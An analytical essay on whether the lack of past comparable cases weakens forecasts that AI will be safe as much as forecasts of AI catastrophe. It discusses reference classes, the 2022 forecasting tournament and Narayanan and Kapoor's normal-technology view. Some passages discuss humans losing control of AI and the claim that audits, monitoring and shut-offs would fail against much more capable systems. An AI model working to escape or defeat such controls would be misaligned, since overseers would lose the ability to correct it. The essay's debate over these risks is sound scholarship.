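# Whether the lack of a reference class undercuts confidence in AI safety as much as predictions of AI doom

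## The question and the ideas it depends on

An AI catastrophe means either human extinction caused by AI or a permanent loss of human control to it. Researchers' estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude. Some critics hold that nobody can justify any estimate, since nothing like it has ever happened. But if they are right, it is unclear how anyone could know that the probability is small.

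In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) advised governments to disregard such estimates, partly because there are no comparable past events from which to calculate the odds. They had also stated, with some confidence, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander agreed that the forecasts were unreliable, but asked whether the uncertainty applied in both directions and how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident in their claim about restrictions. Since neither side could make a confident statement, Englander found it unclear whether leaving AI development unrestricted or doing the opposite was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible,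 and Englander asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

Another commenter used the same thought to make the opposite point, saying that restricting AI because of an unknowable risk might have enormous downsides, which the authors seemed not to have considered.

The answer to Englander's question depends on how much probabilities in general rely on comparable past cases, a problem much older than AI.

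### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. A base rate is how often that outcome occurred in the set. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, which looks at past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and can narrow the class by the driver's age or type of car.

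In an invented example, 5,000 of a city's 100,000 drivers had an accident last year, so the base rate is 5%. Of the 20,000 drivers under thirty, 1,200 had an accident, or 6%. Of the 10,000 who drive a certain small car, 400 did, or 4%. A new customer aged twenty-six who drives that car belongs to all three classes, and the insurer could defend using any of the three rates to estimate the customer's risk.

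Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that insurers' risk estimates might vary by 20% or so with the choice of dataset. That is good enough for a company with thousands of customers, which cares more about total claims than about any one driver. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues more generally that someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem, but that these tools cannot solve it for an individual case. AI catastrophe is an individual case, not one of thousands of similar risks being estimated together.

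### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, which went through three editions between 1866 and 1888, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Venn, John*. Any individual has an indefinite number of properties, and each places him in a different class. Venn's example, John Smith, may be a man of thirty, a resident of India and a cancer patient all at once. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Strictly, he thought, none of these figures belongs to Smith. Each is a fact about a group, which people use because they can't get the fact they want about Smith himself.

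Venn distinguished a mild form of the reference class problem from an aggravated one. In the mild form, the classes nest inside one another, as Englishmen do inside men and men inside mammals. A very narrow class contains cases much like Smith, but too few to estimate a frequency from. Widening the class adds cases, but most of them are not much like him. A sensible person widens the class as long as the gain in numbers outweighs the loss in likeness.

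In the aggravated form of the problem, the classes overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten and benefits nine consumptives in ten (consumption is the old name for tuberculosis), and that Smith is a consumptive Englishman. Both statistics can be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen die in Madeira or nearly all recover there. A doctor forced to choose would use the statistic for consumptives, since the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than his birthplace does. Venn accepted this, but pointed out that the doctor is then using knowledge from outside the two statistics.

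AI is in much the same position as Smith. Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended what they call the normal technology view, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people can and should keep under control. If general-purpose technologies are the reference class, it contains no human extinctions. A commenter on the 2024 essay proposed another class, encounters between peoples of unequal development, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, in which the more powerful side won. A machine more capable than its makers would belong to both classes, and no past case does. Choosing between them depends on a view about which resemblance matters, just as the doctor relies on a view about lungs.

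The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who held that every probability is ultimately a frequency, proposed using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach (1938) asked whether to estimate a forty-year-old tuberculosis patient's chance of dying from the figures for men of forty or from those for people with tuberculosis. His rule selects men of forty with tuberculosis, and a cautious physician will order an X-ray to narrow the class further. Narrowing is pointless when it doesn't change the probability, as when patients are grouped by the first letter of their names.

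Reichenbach justified the rule by counting successful predictions. Let an event B happen in half the cases of a class A. Someone who always bets on B wins half the time. Now split A into two equal parts, A₁, where B happens in a quarter of cases, and A₂, where it happens in three quarters. A gambler who bets against B in A₁ and on B in A₂ wins

½ × ¾ + ½ × ¾ = ¾

of the time. Narrowing the class has raised the success rate from 50% to 75%.

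The rule works only when reliable statistics exist for some class that resembles the case, and it doesn't help with Madeira. Reichenbach later held that when two classes conflict and nobody has data on their overlap, the only option is to collect that data. Some later logicians think a reasonable estimate is often possible without it.

Reichenbach was more hopeful than today's skeptics about assigning probabilities to unusual events. He conceded that nobody could put a number on the chance of a war next year, but he blamed the state of the science and thought that statistics relating wars to social conditions were possible in principle. This hope is harder to extend to AI catastrophe, because wars recur and leave survivors who can count them.

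Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the rivals to frequentism face variants of the reference class problem, so giving probability a meaning other than frequency mostly fails to avoid it. Philosophers usually treat the problem as one for frequentists alone, and often as fatal to them. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event occurs, so someone has to decide how to divide up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it is the support that a body of evidence gives to a statement, so it depends on which evidence one includes. A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, which leaves open how to describe the set-up.

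The reference class problem also arises for subjectivists, who take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. A person can simply believe something to degree 0.1, but if the belief has to be based on evidence, the subjectivist must choose which evidence to use, as in John Smith's case. Some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem, but in Hájek's view they do so by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's inferences or actions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws on this argument to claim that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain the belief.

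A forecaster who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% therefore cannot answer the skeptic by calling that number a personal degree of belief, and neither can an optimist who puts it at 0.01%. But the skeptic's argument loses some force too, because John Smith also has a reference class problem, and doctors still give prognoses. The skeptic has to show that the problem is far worse for AI catastrophe than for Smith. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this when they describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree.

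### The complement rule

The simplest reason for thinking that uncertainty cuts both ways is arithmetical. Write C for an AI catastrophe before some fixed date and p for its probability. Either C happens by then or it does not, so the two probabilities add up to 1:

P(not C) = 1 − p

A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe, p, at 0.03 also puts the probability of no catastrophe at 0.97. Someone who knows only that p lies between 0 and 1 knows just as little about 1 − p. If the evidence confines p to the range from a to b, then 1 − p lies between 1 − b and 1 − a, a range of the same width. For example, if p is between 0.001 and 0.2, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is between 0.8 and 0.999.

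Anything that makes the probability of catastrophe, p, unknowable also makes the probability of no catastrophe, 1 − p, unknowable. A critic cannot consistently hold that nobody can know anything about p and also that p is tiny. Calling p tiny is a claim about p, and a demanding one, because anyone who puts p below 0.0001 puts the chance of no catastrophe above 0.9999.

The symmetry is easy to miss because people often compare probabilities by ratio. In the example above, the highest figure for catastrophe is 200 times the lowest, while the highest figure for its absence is only about 1.25 times the lowest. So the forecast of doom looks worthless and the forecast of safety fairly solid, although both describe the same state of knowledge.

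There is a limit to what the rule covers, since it applies only to exact opposites. The prediction that AI will stay manageable by ordinary means is narrower than the prediction that no catastrophe will occur. AI might cause a terrible war from which people recover, or transform society beyond recognition and leave everyone content. Neither would be a catastrophe in the defined sense, and neither would be normal. So

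P(manageable) ≤ 1 − p

and a person who puts p at 0.1 can give the manageable future at most 0.9, and may well give it less. The optimist who predicts a manageable technology needs more support than someone who merely denies catastrophe, and discrediting another person's doom forecast does not supply it.

### What "equally" could mean

If nobody can justify a probability for catastrophe, nobody can justify one for its absence, because the two must sum to one (the complement rule). Skepticism therefore hurts both predictions equally in the sense that it leaves both without a number. But someone who asks whether it hurts them equally may instead want to know whether each side has to lower its confidence by the same amount.

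How much the lack of a reference class undercuts each side depends on how much that side claimed. Suppose, for illustration, that three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 95%, 5% and 0.01%, and that skeptical arguments persuade them all that they can't defend a range narrower than 1% to 50%. The forecasters at 95% and 0.01% must abandon their positions, while the forecaster at 5% loses little more than the precision of the figure. Other evidence, such as a good theory of how AI systems come to have goals or a long record of how they behave, might still support one prediction over the other without a reference class.

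The question may instead be about policy, that is, whether either prediction still gives a government a reason to act. That depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on probability. Reichenbach gives the example of a friend who may be arriving by train. If the chance is one in three, it is better to go to the station, because the friend's trouble at finding nobody there outweighs a wasted trip. If it is one in a hundred, it is better to stay at home, because ninety-nine wasted trips are worse than the friend once finding nobody there. Someone who knows only that the chance is between those figures still has to go or stay, but the example doesn't show which is better. Even if neither prediction about AI could be given a numerical probability, one of them could still give a government a reason to act if mistakes in one direction were much worse, or harder to undo, than mistakes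 in the other. So the answer can be yes for numerical probabilities and no for confidence, and it can be different again for policy.

### The two camps and the status quo

Reference class skeptics hold that AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class, so estimates of its probability are unjustified. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) takes the skeptical side and distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Opponents of the skeptics hold that not knowing the odds is not evidence of safety. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander borrows the term "reference class tennis" for answering one base rate with another.

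People on either side may appeal to the status quo, but the phrase has two meanings that favor opposite policies. It can mean continuing to build AI under present rules, or it can mean the world as it was before AI, which further building would change. If whoever wants to depart from the status quo must prove their case, the first meaning puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, and the second puts it on the companies that build it.

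## Stating what the skeptical argument denies

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to governments acting on a probability of human extinction, not to forecasting in general. They thought that extinction forecasts might be useful to academics and companies, and that governments could use forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects. But they argued that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models because a forecaster put the risk of extinction at 10%, the people and companies harmed by the restriction can fairly ask how the forecaster arrived at that number.

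Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster can answer skeptics in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, calculating the risk from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. They argued that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

### Past cases, theories and guesses

An estimate from past cases is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the new one, and Narayanan and Kapoor placed events on a scale of resemblance. Coin tosses are at one end, since every toss is much like the last. Car accidents come next, then political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks such classes are useful even for surprises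 like the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that even those events are far less unusual than extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps estimate the main uncertainties, which are how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI and how likely they are to lose control of it.

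Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", so they don't have to claim that AI resembles nothing at all, which makes their argument harder to dismiss. But they don't say how different AI must be from past cases before estimates stop being good enough. Whatever the cutoff is, it applies equally to optimists and pessimists. If the industrial revolution is too unlike advanced AI to show that people will lose control, optimists can't use it to show that people will keep control.

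A theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk of catastrophe is then the frequency of impacts with at least that much energy.

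Nobody has found such a relationship for AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate the computing power an AI would need to match human abilities by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control. An optimist who points out that AI accidents have been mild so far also needs such a relationship. Thousands of mild accidents would be good evidence about catastrophic ones if someone knew how quickly AI accidents become rarer as they become more severe.

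A commenter on the essay raised another difference between asteroids and AI. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so scientists can estimate the risk before considering how to deflect them. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as a normal part of making a good product, so there is no clear baseline risk without precautions. This makes low estimates ambiguous, because a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% may mean that AI is safe, or that it is dangerous but people will take great care. The estimate is a reason to relax precautions only if the forecaster means that AI would be safe without them.

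A forecaster who has neither cases nor a theory can only offer a judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor thought, as Hájek did, that calling an estimate subjective merely excuses the forecaster from explaining the number and doesn't remove the need for evidence. Even a forecaster with a good model would have to guess the chance that the model is wrong, since no model can supply that figure. This guess matters most when the model's estimate is very small. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is. The possibility of a faulty model then adds one in 10,000 to the risk, a hundred times the model's own estimate.

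### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that the estimates are guesses comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they considered the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, only some of whom specialized in AI.

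Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written explanations. The organizers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030 the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the more accurate those predictions were.

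For one question, forecasters estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar reports the medians below, from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor give the quartiles.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too close to zero to read off the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

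The forecasts of an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100. The question also excluded outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control but more than 5,000 people survive. Counting those outcomes, each forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe should be at least as high as their answer. For a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the median forecast was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

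Few participants changed their minds, despite the money on offer for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing faint evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. According to figures quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

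Other results count against low estimates as much as high ones. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so their answers may reflect a general outlook more than knowledge of AI. In a separate survey of the public, the organizers found that the typical estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when they asked for odds instead of percentages. If the format can change an answer that much, one in 15 million is no more trustworthy than 5%. One commenter wondered whether the experts' high figures also came from the percentage format. An employee of the institute thought that the experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, though nobody had tested them.

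Doing well at reciprocal scoring may not be a sign of accuracy about AI, though an optimist might cite the low forecasts of the participants who did best at it. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

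The low medians also partly reflected doubt about how soon advanced AI would arrive. In a later survey, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the economy as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but anyone who cites the tournament as evidence that advanced AI will be safe should use the higher figures.

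### What a track record can prove

People might still trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate but has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons why this doesn't work for AI extinction. Someone who is good at calling elections may have no skill at predicting something so different, and the outcome is too far away to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had since been settled and their views of long-run risk. The least obvious reason is that forecasting scores barely change when someone misjudges the probability of a rare event.

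A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen and 0.98 if it does. The logarithmic penalties are 0.01 and 4.6.

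Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of each event. F reports it exactly, but G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor asked how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

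F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are one event in a hundred. Write ε for G's minimum, 0.01. On one of those events, G's expected Brier penalty exceeds F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, the difference is

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Under the logarithmic score, it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Luck has a much larger effect. Scores on individual events have a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N events has a random error of about √(0.1/N), and F's lead shows only when this error is smaller than the difference between F and G. Leaving out constant factors, N has to be about 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score:

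1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

1/0.01⁶ = 1 trillion

At ten forecasts a day, 100 million would take more than 27,000 years.

These totals depend on F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same events, we could compare them event by event, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule. So Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in calling this kind of overestimation undetectable. But we still couldn't collect 100,000 suitable forecasts for AI catastrophe, because about a thousand of the events would need true probabilities below 1% and would have to resemble AI catastrophe closely enough that skill at forecasting them indicated skill at forecasting it.

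The calculation works almost as well against a forecaster who says one in a million. Let H be perfect except on events with a true probability below 1%, which H always puts at one in a million. H's expected Brier penalty on such an event exceeds F's by almost exactly p², and the average difference is

∫₀^ε p² dp = ε³/3

Under the Brier score, rounding small risks down to almost nothing is as hard to detect as rounding them up to 1%, as G does. A forecaster with a superb record who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million could be F, who is right, or H, who gives that figure for every small risk.

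H is easier to detect under the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. At one in a million, the penalty is still 13.8. Exposing H takes a few hundred times fewer forecasts than exposing G, but still at least hundreds of thousands, and some of the rare events have to happen. If a hundred events each have a true probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who put each at one in a million scores better than one who correctly said 1%, despite being wrong by a factor of 10,000. A forecaster who put extinction at one in a million each year would likewise appear right every year until extinction ended the record.

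Narayanan and Kapoor used the calculation only to warn that forecasters may be overestimating the risk. They set underestimation aside because, in their view, the burden of justifying the numbers falls on people who want restrictions. That argument is about who must provide evidence, and it doesn't make a low estimate any easier to verify.

### Three strengths of skepticism

Someone who calls AI risk estimates worthless may mean that no such probability exists, that no estimate is better than a guess, or only that the estimates are not good enough to justify government coercion. Each claim weakens the optimist's case in a different way.

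If every probability is a frequency and no class of similar cases exists, AI catastrophe has no probability at all. This version of the argument is the worst for optimists, who would have to give up "very unlikely" and "probably fine" along with 0.01%, since those phrases also describe probabilities. They could still argue that catastrophe is impossible, or describe ways for people to keep control, but they couldn't add that these will probably work. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go this far. They say they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and that AI forecasts could in theory become reliable.

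A more moderate skeptic accepts that the probability exists but thinks nobody has grounds for preferring one estimate to another. Narayanan and Kapoor often write as if they hold this view, for instance when they deny that forecasters' hunches about AI are more credible than anyone else's. Anyone who agrees can't rely on the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%, or call the risk "negligible" on the basis of the same sort of judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates and that nobody can know, but by the same reasoning the figures may be vast underestimates.

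The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies this skepticism to both sides. It criticizes numerical estimates of doom but also rejects investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0%, because nobody can rule out an unprecedented event under untested conditions. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* is less consistent. It dismisses forecasts more than about five years ahead as almost useless for policy, but then proposes that estimates of the threat from technology start from zero, because the base rate of human extinction is zero. Zero is also an estimate, and its reference class is a human history without superintelligent machines.

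A month after the essay appeared, Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argued that probabilities are useful even for unique events. Molly Hickman worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. Hickman wrote that people make claims about the future anyway, that they understand words like "negligible" very differently, and that numbers help them see where they disagree. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The optimist gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

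The example is more useful than Hickman may have intended, because the optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

which is one in 100,000, ten times the optimist's stated risk. Nobody needs a reference class to find this mistake. The check is also hardest to pass for people with very low estimates. Anyone at one in a million has to treat every alarming development as either extremely improbable or almost irrelevant.

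A consistent forecast can still be inaccurate. Hickman cited the war in Ukraine as evidence that forecasts can inform people about unusual events. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while news outlets were still publishing predictions that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a fair reply to the claim that forecasting works only for routine events. But invasions have happened many times before, and the forecasters learned within three months whether they were right, so their success shows little about forecasts of AI extinction.

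The mildest form of skepticism, which Narayanan and Kapoor officially defend, is that the estimates are too weak to justify restricting people's freedom. This hardly affects optimists. They can still believe that the risk is low, and investors and companies can act on that belief, but they cannot impose it on others. If a government made AI control of the power grid compulsory because a forecaster put the danger at 0.01%, the people who depended on the grid could demand the same justification as a company barred from releasing its model. However, optimists cannot use this view to show that the risk is low, because it concerns what governments may do and is compatible with any level of risk.

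This view depends on separating a probability from the confidence behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, define confidence as the degree to which analysts believe they have a sound basis for their estimate. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful research shows an even race, or because the analyst hasn't studied the race at all. Likewise, a doctor may tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it. After many tests, the doctor may say the same on much stronger evidence. An optimist who relies on the safety of past technologies is at best in the position of the doctor before the tests, and has no figure for AI comparable to the known rate of the disease.

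Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would be likely to change with further study. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and conclude that AI risk forecasts do badly on evidence and on range of opinion. They don't assess whether further study would be likely to change the forecasts, which can decide whether a government should act on a poorly supported estimate or wait.

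In 2007, US intelligence analysts were almost certain that a building in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons program, but the head of the CIA told President Bush that he could say so only with low confidence because he had found no other parts of the program. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so there was time to learn more. President Obama had worse evidence in 2011 that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95% and the agency's deputy director at 60%, and Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report estimates as low as 30 or 40%. Obama had asked for more information the previous autumn, but by spring the analysts had run out of practical ways to get it. Every week of delay gave the people in the compound another chance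 to leave, so he ordered the raid.

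## Finding what a confident safety prediction rests on

How much support an optimist needs depends on what they predict. People who sound equally relaxed about AI may be making very different claims.

### Three kinds of safety claim

Some optimists put the chance of extinction very low, such as one in a million. Others describe the future they consider most likely, in which AI spreads slowly and people stay in charge of it, without saying how likely the alternatives are. An engineer who has tested one AI system may report only that this system can't do serious harm.

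A very low estimate of the risk needs the most support. Without a theory like the one for asteroids, that support has to come from a long record of similar cases in which nothing went wrong, and the estimate depends heavily on which record is chosen. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to derive the chance that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction by 2070 from a range of reference classes. The results ran from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how the classes were interpreted and combined. The estimates for AI taking control of the resources that people now control were higher, from 5% to 60%. An optimist's estimate of one in a million is a hundred times lower than the lowest extinction estimate, so it must rest on something other than these reference classes.

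Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of doom of their own, but they once came close. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they mentioned that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that a techno-optimist would put the chance at roughly one in 7,000. They were commenting on who counts as a techno-optimist, not estimating the risk.

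Describing the most likely future takes much less evidence. If we line up all possible futures from the least disruptive to the most, the median is the one with half of the probability on either side. Someone might give a 60% chance to AI as an ordinary technology, 25% to upheavals that people survive and control, and 15% to catastrophe. The median future would then be ordinary, although 15% is higher than the extinction estimates of at least three quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. A few past technologies may be enough for a claim about the median, because the forecaster doesn't have to know whether something happens once in a thousand cases.

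A finding about one existing system needs a reference class too, but engineers can collect one if their tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), describes a case where the tests did not. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already noticed. Researchers could find the mistake because sepsis is common. Even a sound finding covers only the system that engineers tested, and is little evidence about its more capable successors.

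### The grounds of the normal technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities, though they make predictions that events could prove wrong. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades. They also argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. That goes well beyond a claim about the median, because a 15% chance of catastrophe would leave the median unchanged, but few people would then agree that drastic policies were unnecessary.

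Their first reason is that technologies spread slowly, and if AI does too, institutions will have time to notice harm and correct it. A company has to turn a new method into a product, and then its customers have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same slowness in AI. They examined about fifty uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

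The main reply came later in 2025 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest ones determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but a study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The users who matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model immediately, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The history of factories is good evidence about how quickly ordinary businesses change, but much weaker evidence about these users.

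Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason is that people can prevent AI from gaining power even if they can't prevent it from becoming more capable. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but suggest stopping capability from turning into power through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. They expect companies to want these controls because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among makers of self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise and Uber.

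Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this part of the case depends less on history than on a claim about ability. They write that control is much easier if AI never becomes meaningfully more capable than people who are using AI themselves. The AI Futures Project agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods could work on AI of roughly human ability, but expects them to fail against anything much more capable, just as a good password stops ordinary hackers but not the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. It also doubts that companies will be careful. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took the chatbot down, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But it did so only after releasing it to millions of people, and soon restored it, which fits the AI Futures Project's doubts.

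Narayanan and Kapoor's third reason, the comparison with earlier technologies, supports the other two. They assume that AI, despite obvious differences, is similar enough to electricity or the internet that the usual patterns will hold unless someone produces specific evidence that they won't. So they do have a reference class, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who rejects it.

### Whether the two essays contradict each other

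In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the industrial revolution is no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In a 2025 essay they repeated that AI risk has no useful reference class, but also used electricity and the industrial revolution to describe AI's future. A critic could suspect them of accepting historical comparisons only when they are reassuring.

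They have a good defense, which is that they are using history to answer different questions. Businesses have reorganized around new technologies several times, so there is a record of how long that takes, but there is none of people trying to control machines more capable than themselves. Good evidence on the first question may be no help with the second.

The 2024 essay allowed that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can provide "qualitative insights", and objected only to deriving numbers from them. History can reveal a mechanism even when it gives no frequency. For example, electrification was slow because factory owners had to rebuild their factories, and anyone can check whether law firms or hospitals will have to reorganize in a similar way to benefit from AI. If they will, that is a reason to expect delay without counting how many earlier technologies were delayed, just as the doctor's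 knowledge of lungs in Venn's example came from outside the statistics.

This defense removes the contradiction, but it also lets pessimists use history in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that companies have very often cut corners on safety to beat competitors, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. They are reassured because these races ended once regulators made companies pay for the harm they caused. A pessimist can reply that regulators often acted only after many people had died, and that acting afterward doesn't work for a disaster that leaves no regulators.

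Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI accidents to accidents in nuclear power, not to nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe reactors, because a reactor accident mostly harms the country that allowed it. The comparison works if the damage from an AI failure stays local. People who fear losing control of AI believe it won't, so for them the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

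Both sides can therefore cite historical mechanisms, but neither can derive probabilities from them. Slow adoption is a reason to expect some time to react, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 99.9% instead of 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent as long as they describe only the median outcome.

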